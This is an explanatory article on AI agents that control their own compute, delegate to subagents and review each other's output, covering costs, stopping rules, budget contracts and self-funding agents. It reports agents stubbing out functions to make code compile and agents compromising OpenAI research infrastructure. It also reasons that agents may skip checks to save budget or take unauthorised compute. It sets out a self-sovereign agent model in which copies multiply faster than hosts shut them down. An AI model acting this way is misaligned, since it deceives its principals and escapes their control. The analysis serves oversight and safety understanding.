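# AI agents that manage their own computation and check each other's work: risks and verification

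## What these agents are and what they are allowed to do

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to act towards a goal instead of only answering. The model is usually a large language model, a program that reads text and continues it, and the tools let it search the web, edit files, run other programs or send messages. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account from the company behind the Claude models, defines agents in nearly the same way. A chatbot that explains how to repair a faulty program becomes an agent when it can open the program, change it, run it and try again.

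During 2025 and 2026, companies began letting agents make decisions that employees and their managers used to make. An agent may now choose how much computation to use on a task, pass parts of the task to other agents, and accept or reject what they return. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that such delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. They draw on the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal entrusts a task to another party whose motives differ from its own. In their view, most current AI agents arguably have no hidden aims. But a badly stated objective can have a similar effect, because an agent may score well on the stated measure without serving the measure's purpose.

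### A software job, step by step

Suppose an engineer at a freight company asks an agent to move a 40-file billing program from an ageing programming language to a newer one without changing what it does. The company is the principal, meaning the person, organisation or agent for whom a task is done. The agent reads the old files, writes a plan and starts 40 more agents, one for each file. An agent that splits a task and assigns the parts is an orchestrator, and an agent that receives a part is a subagent. Anthropic found that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. With vaguer instructions, subagents repeated one another's searches or left gaps.

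Each subagent works in rounds. The software around the model sends it the instructions and the old file. The model outputs an action, such as opening another file or compiling the new code. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text so far and sends the whole text back to the model. The rounds continue until the model outputs a message that the file is done or the subagent reaches a limit.

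Every round costs money because providers bill by the token. Tokens are the units in which language models read and write text, and each is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Compute is the processing an agent uses, measured in tokens, processor hours or money. In *Agents of Change*, Krejsa and Şerban von Davier distinguish training, which builds a model, from inference, which applies the model to a new case. They point out that conventional software costs almost nothing to run one more time, whereas inference takes substantial computation at every use.

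Suppose the provider charges $5 per million tokens the model reads and $25 per million it writes. If a subagent needs 30 rounds for one file, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 1,000 in each, it reads 600,000 tokens ($3.00) and writes 30,000 ($0.75). At that rate, 40 files cost $150. Reading accounts for most of the cost because the model rereads the accumulated text in every round. In Anthropic's 2025 data, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many as chats.

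When a subagent finishes, the orchestrator sends the old file and the new one to another agent, which looks for differences in behaviour. The subagent is now the producing agent, whose output is under review, and the reviewer is the checking agent, which accepts or rejects that output. The checking agent works against a specification, which states what a correct output must satisfy. Here the specification is short (the new program must do what the old one did), but testing it fully could take a long time. If the checking agent reads 40,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for each file, review adds $10 to the bill, for a total of $160, excluding the orchestrator's own use. The orchestrator could also decide, without approval from anyone at the freight company, to have every file written three times, have all the versions reviewed and keep the best, which would raise the total to $480.

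*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a real job of this kind. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, which consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig. Over 11 days in May 2026, up to 64 instances of Claude at a time rewrote it in the language Rust. One instance wrote each change, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled cleanly but would have released the same memory twice, which can crash a program.

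Before the new version went into the main codebase, the job had used 690 million output tokens, 5.9 billion fresh input tokens and 72 billion cached input tokens, so the agents read more than a hundred tokens for every one they wrote. Cached input is text the provider has already processed and charges less to read again. At list prices, the total cost was about $165,000.

### Three separate powers

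The freight company's orchestrator decides how much compute to use, judges other agents' output with the help of a checking agent, and does work that earns or saves money. These powers often occur together, but an agent can have any one of them without the others.

Control over compute covers the number of subagents, the model each one runs on, the number and length of attempts, and when to stop. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes workflows in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which Claude picks the model for each subagent and so, in effect, its price. An agent can also control its compute without a second agent or a customer. Krejsa and Şerban von Davier mention reasoning models that adjust their effort to the difficulty they detect in a problem, and such a model, working on a hobbyist's riddle, controls only its own compute. An agent can choose how much to spend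 without owning the money, as the orchestrator does when it draws on the freight company's account. An agent that obtains funds for itself, which it may do to varying degrees, goes further.

Judging another agent's output is a power when the verdict decides whether the work goes forward or back, and only advice when everyone may ignore it. Anthropic graded its research system with a model that scored each output from 0.0 to 1.0 against a list of criteria and gave it a pass or a fail. This judge was too simple to count as an agent. It got one call per output, so it had no control over its compute, and it did no work for a customer. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent held a similar power to the judge's, making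 the final decision on whether each finding was new and valid.

Agents can do commercially valuable work without managing their own computation or checking each other's output. The instances of Claude that wrote Bun's new code did not review it, and Sumner fixed how many of them ran at once. The value of their work is harder to determine. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the $165,000 cost look low. But Sumner also writes that the team would never have spent that year and would realistically have kept fixing bugs one at a time, so the saving is measured against a project that nobody would have started. The estimate also comes from an employee of Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model.

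Distinguishing between these powers matters most when one agent has all of them. If the freight company gives its orchestrator a fixed budget of $200, money spent on review can't be spent on writing code. An orchestrator told to finish all 40 files can then do so by paying for fewer checks, and someone who looks only at the finished program and the total bill would not notice.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

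Agents are often called "autonomous" in two different senses. An agent may act without a person approving each step, or it may have no sponsor, so that nobody else pays for its compute, holds its accounts or rents the machine it runs on. The agents that rewrote Bun were autonomous only in the first sense. In the busiest hour they recorded 695 changes to the code, far more than one engineer could have approved one by one. They still depended entirely on a sponsor. Anthropic supplied a model it had not yet released, and Sumner set up the rented machine but left the disk speed at its default, which made work freeze for minutes at a time.

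The reverse combination is also possible. An agent that paid for its own hosting out of trading profits, but needed a signature for every trade, would have little freedom of action but considerable financial independence. Tomašev and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as one dimension of delegation and separately list cost, resource requirements, monitoring and the ease of verifying a result. A principal can let an agent choose its method and still fix its budget and watch it continuously. A reader told that an agent worked "autonomously" therefore learns little about who was paying or who could have stopped it.

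### How common agent teams are in late 2026

The best figures come from the companies that build the agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that its agent Codex had become the main AI tool in every department of the company by about April, including legal and recruiting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for each workday of human labour; before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. By October, according to the report's November instalment, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, and agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), citing the same report, adds that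 two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at their daily peaks. Orchestration has also become an ordinary product outside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes sessions with tens to hundreds of parallel subagents, a feature the company offers on all its paid plans.

OpenAI's staff are a poor sample of workers in general, since they use their employer's product and may not pay list prices for it. The figures also mix single agents with teams. In August 2026 Anthropic still described true multiagent systems, meaning groups of long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, as being in their infancy. Agents already worked together efficiently when one could treat another as a tool, with a defined request and a defined result, as in the freight example.

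The largest documented team worked on mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how roughly 10,000 concurrent agents proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, by which time they had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it there took another 17 hours. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). People chose the problem, moved agents to it from other problems and passed useful results between groups. The size of the team was partly a guess. In Understanding AI's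 *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, and that the company had not run the comparison because of its cost.

### Budgets, checks and oversight

Like people, an agent may not always know how much compute a task needs. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for simple questions, until the company added rules about effort to the instructions. Shared resources make the problem worse. When Anthropic let agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. So it matters how an agent behaves when it controls its own budget, especially what makes it stop.

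It is also unclear how much a check by an agent proves. Two agents reviewed every line of the new Bun, and the finished program passed a test suite with more than a million assertions. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, which a reviewer comparing the two could easily miss. In one case, a command that updated the program's records sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs such a command in every version of a program, while Rust removes it from the version that users receive. The reviewers were also instances of the same model as the writers, so they may have tended to overlook the same things.

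The agents wrote a million new lines of code in 11 days, at a peak rate of about 1,300 lines a minute, so Sumner could not oversee the work by reading every line. Sumner read a good part of the code beside the original, checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, confirmed that the tests were really running, and decided to merge the code. When the agents were told to make the code compile and did so by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

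Researchers at OpenAI intervene often too. OpenAI found that over the six months before its September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People also still set research priorities and decided whether to deploy a system. In July the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

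## How an agent decides how much compute to use

An agent that starts 50 subagents for a simple question uses too much compute, and an agent that submits a flawed first draft without rereading it uses too little. Rational metareasoning, the theory of how to judge what further computation is worth, is much older than language models. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good each proposed choosing computations by how much they were likely to improve a decision. Good wanted to use the idea to control the search in chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it between 1988 and 1991 and applied it to a program that played the board game Othello.

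### The value of a computation

The theory separates the choice of an action, such as which answer to submit, from the choice of whether to compute more before acting. For a single computation, the value is:

(expected value of the best action after computing) − (expected value of the best action now) − (cost of computing)

*Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out Russell and Wefald's full definition of a computation's value, which also counts the gains and costs of the further computations that would sensibly follow. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and takes the action that looks best. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to language models.

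Suppose a task pays $10 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The agent's current answer has a 70% chance of being right. Each pass, in which the agent rereads and revises its work, costs $0.50. The first pass raises the chance to 78% and the second to 81%.

| Further passes | Chance of a right answer | Expected payment | Cost of passes | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | $7.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |
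| 1 | 78% | $7.80 | $0.50 | $7.30 |
| 2 | 81% | $8.10 | $1.00 | $7.10 |

The first pass adds $0.80 of value and costs $0.50, so it is worth running. The second also costs $0.50 but adds only $0.30, so the agent should stop after one pass, even though a second would make the answer more accurate. If the task paid $20, the second pass would add $0.60 and would be worth running.

Now suppose the agent wrongly believes that its first answer is 95% likely to be right, when the true chance is 70%. By its estimate, even a pass that removed every error would gain only $0.50 and break even, so the agent stops at once. It applies the stopping rule correctly, but because its estimate is wrong, over 1,000 such tasks it delivers about 300 wrong answers instead of 220 and gives up $300 in net value.

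### Looking more than one step ahead

An agent can rarely calculate these values exactly. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best possible sequence of computations is intractable, as Russell and Wefald acknowledged, but that some metareasoning can still be better than none. A common shortcut is to assume that at most one more computation will follow. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever this shortcut favours computing, the optimal policy does too. But an agent using the shortcut often stops too early, because it can take more than one computation to change a decision.

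A yes-or-no question shows why. An agent has an answer that is 70% likely to be right, the question again pays $10, and each further attempt costs $0.30 and is equally accurate. A second attempt has no value by itself. If it agrees with the first, the answer stands, and if it disagrees, the agent has a tie and no reason to switch. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore stops. But the majority of three independent attempts is right 78.4% of the time, which adds $0.84 for at most $0.60. (The calculation needs the attempts to err independently, and repeated attempts by one model may not.)

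Hay and colleagues also proved that the average number of computations an optimal agent performs is at most the value of knowing the right answer for certain divided by the cost of one computation. In the first example, certainty would be worth $3, so at $0.50 a pass the optimal agent makes no more than six passes on average. A single run can be much longer. In one of their cases, new evidence keeps cancelling the old. Each time the evidence returns to even, the agent faces the same choice as at the start, and the money it has already spent doesn't affect whether the next step is worth its cost. The agent can therefore spend more on a decision than the decision is worth, though the longer such a run is, the less likely it is to happen. A principal who wants a guaranteed maximum has to add a budget.

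### Deadlines and unfinished work

An agent deciding how much to compute should account for the delay as well as the compute it uses. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes a system that must decide whether to give a costly treatment to an intensive-care patient who is struggling to breathe. More computation makes the system's estimate of the patient's condition more precise, but the patient has to wait. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The result rises to a peak and then falls, and the system should act at the peak. If the patient gets worse, the factor falls faster, and a crude method that gives a usable estimate early can become a better choice than one that would eventually have been more precise.

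Deciding how long to compute also takes computation, as does deciding how long to spend on that decision. Horvitz says in a footnote that designers have to limit this effort by experience or rule of thumb, because otherwise the analysis never ends.

Acting early only helps if unfinished work is useful. An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready and improves it as it runs. A contract algorithm receives its budget in advance and may have no answer if interrupted before the budget is used up. In 1991, Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to turn a contract algorithm into an anytime algorithm. They run the contract algorithm with a budget of 1 unit, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep the latest finished result. An interruption after 30 units, for example, returns the result of the 8-unit run. The last finished run always had more than a quarter of the total time before the interruption.

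A subagent translating a billing file is closer to a contract algorithm, because half a translated file won't compile. If it first writes a crude version that works and then improves it, its principal can stop it at any point after that and still have a working file. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to be interruptible in a similar way, by cutting off their reasoning at varying budgets so that a model learns to have a good answer whenever it is stopped.

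### How well agents judge their own needs

To apply the stopping rule, an agent needs to estimate how much compute the next step will use and how much it will gain. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the first kind of estimate in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran coding agents built on eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems, and asked each model to predict its token use before starting. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and every model underestimated. Token use could differ by a factor of up to 30 between two runs on the same problem, although the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

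Using more tokens often didn't improve accuracy. Accuracy rose a little from the run that used the fewest tokens to the run that used the next fewest, then levelled off. In the runs that used the most, agents viewed and edited files they had already seen much more often. Agents also used more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. A perfect metareasoner would give up early on a problem it can't solve, but these agents kept retrying. All eight models date from 2025, and later models may be better at deciding how much compute to use.

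People would not necessarily set better budgets than an agent by looking at the task. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the problems experts expected to take a developer under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. A short trial may be more informative, since *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a cheap probe could predict the cost of a new coding task.

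*Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) applies the theory in a controller that divides a user-set budget among searching further, sampling more answers and verifying existing ones. The controller first estimates how uncertain the current answer is. This estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that answers rated 80% likely to be right are right about 80% of the time. The controller then estimates how much reliability each kind of computation would add and allocates the next part of the budget accordingly. Verification is a series of checks that can stop early.

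Patel tested the method with GPT-5 and GPT-4o on school and competition mathematics, factual questions that need several steps, and short programming exercises. The comparison methods searched to a fixed depth, took the most common of several answers, or verified every answer. Anytime Verified Agents reached the same levels of reliability with less compute and comparable accuracy. These problems are much shorter than a 40-file job, in which one step may lead to hundreds more.

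The method also depends on its calibration, because a controller that assigns 95% confidence to an answer with a 70% chance of being correct will stop too early, however well it divides the budget. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) makes a similar point about learned predictors of difficulty, which can work well while incoming tasks resemble the ones they were trained on. Giving every task the same budget avoids that dependence, but it either uses too much compute on easy tasks or searches too little on hard ones.

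### Dividing a budget among agents

A system with several agents also has to divide compute among them. In a hierarchy, an orchestrator gives each subagent part of its own budget. Alternatively, agents can bid. Under the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, a manager announces a task, other agents bid to do it, and the manager awards it to the most suitable bidder. In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed running computer systems as markets, in which programs would pay one another for processor time and storage. Spawn, a system described in 1992, tried this on a network of workstations. Programs bid for time on idle machines, and the highest bidder paid the amount of the second-highest bid. A program could also fund subtasks from its own allowance, so Spawn combined a market with a hierarchy.

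Suppose three subagents estimate that the next hour of processing would be worth $0.80, $0.30 and $0.10 to them. In a second-price auction, each does best by bidding its true estimate, so the first wins and pays the second-highest bid, $0.30. The auctioneer doesn't need to know anything about the three tasks. But an overconfident agent will bid too little for compute to check its own work, just as it would stop too early when working alone. The allowance still limits total spending, at least until agents can buy compute with money they have earned.

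*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes the most detailed recent scheme for a hierarchy of agents. Each agent works under a contract that specifies its inputs, required output, permitted tools, resource budget, time limit, success criteria and conditions for ending the work. The budget can cover several resources at once, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5. The contract ends when the agent reaches any one of the limits.

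An orchestrator can write contracts for its subagents, but the subagents' budgets may not add up to more than its own. Suppose it has 100,000 tokens and holds back 10% for coordination and surprises. If it expects the work of three subagents to be in the ratio 3:2:1, it gives them 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens. If the first finishes after using 25,000, the remaining 20,000 go back into the shared pool. A subagent that starts other subagents has to give them tokens from its own share, so the original limit holds however long the delegation chain is. All eight of the agent frameworks that Ye and Tan reviewed could limit time and the number of rounds, but none had this rule.

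Ye and Tan tested the scheme in four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, small models from 2025. In the first, one agent wrote solutions to 70 programming problems and another tested them and asked for revisions. With contracts, the pair had a limit of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and regular reports of their remaining budget. Without contracts, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. Contracts cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The standard deviation without contracts was about 73,000 tokens, so a few very long runs made up much of the total. Since average use under contract was far below the token limit, most of the reduction probably came from the limit on rounds and the budget reports.

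The agents with contracts solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% without. The difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. If the loss is real, it may outweigh the savings. At $5 per million tokens, using 31,145 fewer tokens saves about $0.16 per problem, but if each solved problem is worth $10, a 7.1-percentage-point drop in the success rate loses an average of $0.71 per problem.

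Another experiment tested a model on 50 logic puzzles under three settings. It solved 70% with no extended reasoning and an 8-second limit, 76% with low effort and 10 seconds, and 86% with medium effort and 30 seconds. The second increase in reasoning improved the score more than the first, so an agent that judged by the first alone might have stopped too soon. But the time limits also differed, and the gains were only three puzzles and then five.

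The budget rule held in all 50 trials of a third experiment, in which researcher, analyst and reporter agents shared 100,000 tokens. This mainly confirms that the software added up the budgets correctly before assigning them. In the fourth experiment, which covered 24 urgent crisis messages, contracts cut token use by 23% with no significant change in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything.

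### Runaway bills

Ye and Tan open with a story about a system without such limits. They write that in late 2025, two of the four agents in a research system fell into a loop of clarification requests that ran unnoticed for 11 days, and the team received a bill for $47,000. The mechanism is plausible. One agent asked for help, the other asked what it meant, and neither could end the conversation. Each message looked like ordinary work, but after the first few exchanges, further messages added nothing.

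The $47,000 figure is less reliable. Ye and Tan cite an article in Tech Startups, and Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story back to a post on Medium. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) identifies the company as GetOnStack, which was developing a product to prevent such failures, and warns that the company's account is promotional. The account lists costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 for four successive weeks. These add up to $25,658, and neither Anhaia nor ZenML explains the other $21,342. The story is still reasonable evidence that agents can get stuck in expensive loops.

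In a smaller but better-sourced case, Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, told Lichtenberg (2026, *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*) that he had spent $1,000 on a weekend coding session. The account automatically added $1,000 whenever it ran out, and Jenkins, unlike many of Maxio's staff, had no spending limit. He blamed the agent's mistakes for much of the waste, but said he had also approved one suggestion after another until the project had gone in a useless direction. Lichtenberg also repeats reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI coding budget within four months.

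Vague instructions can have the same effect as missing limits. George Sivulka, chief executive of the AI company Hebbia, describes agents that repeatedly call themselves to correct for bad instructions as "spending tokens on spending tokens" (Fortune, 2026).

### What a hard cap prevents

A hard cap stops an agent from starting new work once it has spent a set amount. It would have ended the clarification loop, and Anhaia suggests that even a cap of $50 per conversation would have been enough. A hard cap doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation or judgement. Telling a model its budget is a weaker control. Ye and Tan, citing earlier research, note that models often overrun a tight budget.

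An agent can exceed even a hard cap, because providers report the tokens a call has used only after it ends. The cap can block the next call but can't stop the current one from going over. One agent in Ye and Tan's research experiment had a limit of 40,000 tokens and used 56,000 before the system halted it. If hundreds of subagents have calls in progress when the money runs out, each call can add to the bill. Slow billing increases the overspend. In *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that a spending cap took effect after four days instead of ten minutes. The sums were small, and nobody has confirmed the account.

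A cap also doesn't improve how an agent spends the money it is allowed. An agent with $50 can waste all of it, or stop after $1 because it is overconfident. A cap that is too low rules out passes that would have been worth their cost, and if the work is useless until finished, the agent may spend the whole budget and deliver nothing useful. If an account refills automatically, its balance does not cap the agent's spending.

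### An agent that sets its own checking budget

The freight company's orchestrator has $200 to translate 40 files and decides how much to spend on checking. Under the theory, a check is one more computation, which the agent should run when the expected gain exceeds the cost. But the expected gain depends on how likely the work is to be wrong, and here the agent responsible for the work estimates that likelihood.

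At the prices used earlier, writing a file costs $3.75 and checking it costs $0.25. Suppose a file is worth $10 if right and nothing if wrong, a check catches 80% of wrong files and never rejects a right one, and rewriting a rejected file always fixes it. Catching a wrong file then gains $6.25 after the cost of the rewrite. If 30% of files are wrong, a check is worth $1.50 on average, six times its price. An orchestrator that estimates the error rate at only 5% would value the check at $0.25, the same as its price, and have no reason to buy it. If it skips the checks and the true rate is 30%, the company receives about 12 wrong files instead of two or three and loses $50 in net value. The orchestrator also gets none of the rejections that would have corrected its estimate.

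Better calibration would solve this problem, but an orchestrator instructed only to finish all 40 files would still have a reason to skip checks, even if its estimate of the error rate were accurate. To an outside observer, skipping checks for this reason looks the same as skipping them out of overconfidence.

An agent that is required to "verify" its work can still choose a weak check to save resources. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak verification, such as seeing whether a model gives the same answer several times, from strong verification, in which a user inspects the output and guides the model until the result can be trusted. Weak verification is fast but unreliable, while strong verification is resource-intensive. Checking everything as thoroughly as possible also has drawbacks. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang)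 points out that further reasoning can repair a failed attempt, but can also waste compute on a right answer or change it into a wrong one. Its controller, which decides when to intervene, is trained using the recorded results of earlier interventions. These are better evidence than a model's confidence in its latest answer.

The freight company could apply the same idea by having someone other than the orchestrator test a sample of finished files and using the error rate to set the checking budget. It could then reserve $10 of the $200 for checks, enough for one per file, and bar the orchestrator from spending that money on writing. It would also have to specify the kind of check, or inspect random files itself often enough to remove any benefit from skipping the work.

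## When an agent obtains and pays for its own compute

A budget limits an agent's compute use only if the agent has no other way to get compute. When the freight company's orchestrator has spent its $200, it might ask the company for another $50, run work on the company's idle servers without permission, or earn money by translating files for someone else. It could gain the same amount of compute each way, but who decides whether it gets that compute would differ, and in some cases nobody would decide.

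### Granted, requested, taken and earned compute

An agent that spends a granted budget has only the freedom its principal gave it, even if nobody approves each purchase. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes an AI that runs a business with $100 on a prepaid card. The AI chooses what to sell and at what price, but a person opened the accounts and supplied the money. An automatic refill, like the one that funded Branden Jenkins's weekend coding session, is also a grant because the account's owner set it up, although *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) compares it to a tap.

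An agent that asks for more compute leaves the decision to someone else. iLands is a platform with about 80,000 active agents, according to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*. Each agent pays its running costs from a stock of tokens and pauses when they run out. A paused agent keeps its memory, and people can top up its tokens, according to smartmania.cz's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat*. Requests can become a nuisance in large numbers. Researchers have received a flood of emails from agents asking for money or time, according to a Nature report cited by newmoney.

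An agent takes compute when it uses machines or accounts for a purpose their owner didn't allow. It may have had permission to use the same machines for something else, so you can't always detect the problem by checking who had access.

An agent can buy compute with money it has earned. Pip, an iLands agent, emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin to look for small paid jobs, and soon had one worth $20 and another worth $50. Two articles disagree about whether Shevlin or someone else paid the $50. If Pip spends the money on tokens, it has paid for its own compute. But iLands still runs Pip and could switch it off, however much money Pip has.

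### Self-sovereign agents

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe what an agent would need in order to do without a sponsor altogether. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties:

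- **Operational independence:** it carries out tasks without real-time human oversight.
- **Resource autonomy:** it acquires, manages and spends enough funds or compute to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

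This is a demanding definition of resource autonomy. Under a looser and more common one, an agent has it if it can obtain, hold and spend funds or compute without a person approving each step. The agent with the $100 prepaid card can spend freely, but it falls well short of Qu and colleagues' standard because its sponsor provided everything it has.

They arrange the properties into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
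|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and carry out long tasks on a sponsor's accounts | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access |
| 2 | Hold and spend its own funds, and earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down its machine or account |
| 3 | Start copies on other machines and continue through them | Shutdowns that happen faster than new copies appear |
| 4 | Also revise its own strategies, tools and code | No single company or authority |

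The agents that rewrote Bun were at Level 1. An agent with a million dollars and one rented machine is at Level 2 at most, since the money is no help once the host turns the machine off. None of the levels requires an agent to be conscious or to choose its own purpose. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets a fixed objective, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and that the agent changes only how it pursues that objective.

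### The break-even condition

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, is at least equal to its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue, and E[R] is its expected value. The costs are inference, outside tools, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and the compute and tool use wasted on failed attempts.

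Suppose an agent takes on ten small programming jobs a day at $6 each, and customers pay only for work they accept. Each attempt costs $3.00 in inference and $0.50 in tools. The agent also pays $3 a day for a server and $1 in transaction fees.

| Daily figures | 6 of 10 jobs succeed | 7 of 10 jobs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $36.00 | $42.00 |
| Inference for successful jobs | $18.00 | $21.00 |
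| Tools for successful jobs | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Server | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Transaction fees | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Failed attempts | $14.00 | $10.50 |
| **Surplus or loss** | **−$3.00** | **+$3.00** |

Total cost is $39 in both columns, because a failed job uses as much compute as a successful one. The agent breaks even at a success rate of 65%. At 60%, it loses $3 a day, but someone who left out the cost of failed attempts would calculate a surplus of $11.

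An agent can meet the condition on average and still run out of money. If each job independently has a 70% chance of success, the agent loses money on about 35% of days, so it needs a reserve. Without a sponsor to cover a bad week, it stops when its balance reaches zero.

An agent this close to break-even also has a strong reason to check less of its work. At the $0.25 per check used earlier, checking all ten jobs would cost $2.50 of its $3.00 daily surplus. The checks would pay for themselves if they turned even one more failure into a paid job. But if customers rarely notice mistakes, an agent concerned only with its balance keeps more money by delivering unchecked work.

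### The takedown condition

For an agent to persist through copies, Qu and colleagues require new instances to appear faster than others can take them down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Each λ (lambda) is a rate, such as instances per day. Suppose there are 20 instances and, on average, each starts a copy every 10 days and runs for 20 days before a host shuts it down. Two new instances appear each day and one disappears, so the population grows. If hosts get better at finding instances and shut each one down after an average of five days, four disappear each day and the population shrinks.

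The two conditions are connected because copies cost money. An agent with a surplus of $3 a day that needs $30 to set up a copy can afford one every ten days. The copies may also compete for the same jobs, which would lower each one's surplus. Instances that run out of money also count as losses, even if nobody has tried to stop them.

As with revenue, a favourable average does not guarantee survival. If instances copy themselves and disappear independently at the rates in the first example, a single starting instance has a 50% chance of eventually leaving no survivors. With 20 starting instances, the chance falls to about one in a million, but only because they fail independently. If all 20 use the same host or the same company's model, one decision by that host or company can shut them all down, however fast they are multiplying.

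### Why agents with different goals might seek resources

An agent may try to fund itself simply because someone told it to. pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes Automaton, a 2026 project that gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet and deducts the agent's running costs from the balance. The experiment ends if the balance reaches zero. If the agent makes a profit, it can pay for a copy of itself.

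The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced agents would tend to seek resources even if nobody asked them to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe the thesis as a claim about any sufficiently goal-directed agent, which will tend to acquire resources because they are useful for almost any objective. The argument can be laid out as four premises:

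1. The agent has a goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve it.
2. More resources would help it achieve the goal, almost whatever the goal is.
3. The agent can recognise this and is able to get the resources.
4. Nothing in its goal, its training or its surroundings outweighs the benefit of getting them.

**The agent has a goal.** An instruction can give an agent a lasting goal, as "earn enough to keep running" does. A critic can object that a language model given a task follows the instruction and then stops, without weighing its actions against any lasting goal, and Qu and colleagues themselves treat current models as instruction-following systems. This objection is weaker for Automaton than for a subagent that translates one file.

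**More resources would help.** This premise is weaker for the many goals that need only a limited amount. Once the freight company has 40 correct files, further compute adds nothing. The orchestrator is never completely certain that the files are correct, so it could always use more compute to check them again, but the benefit soon becomes tiny. If a file worth $10 is already 99% likely to be right, certainty adds at most $0.10. The premise is strongest for goals with no upper limit, such as earning as much as possible, and for agents that pay nothing for extra compute, since even a very small gain could make taking it worthwhile.

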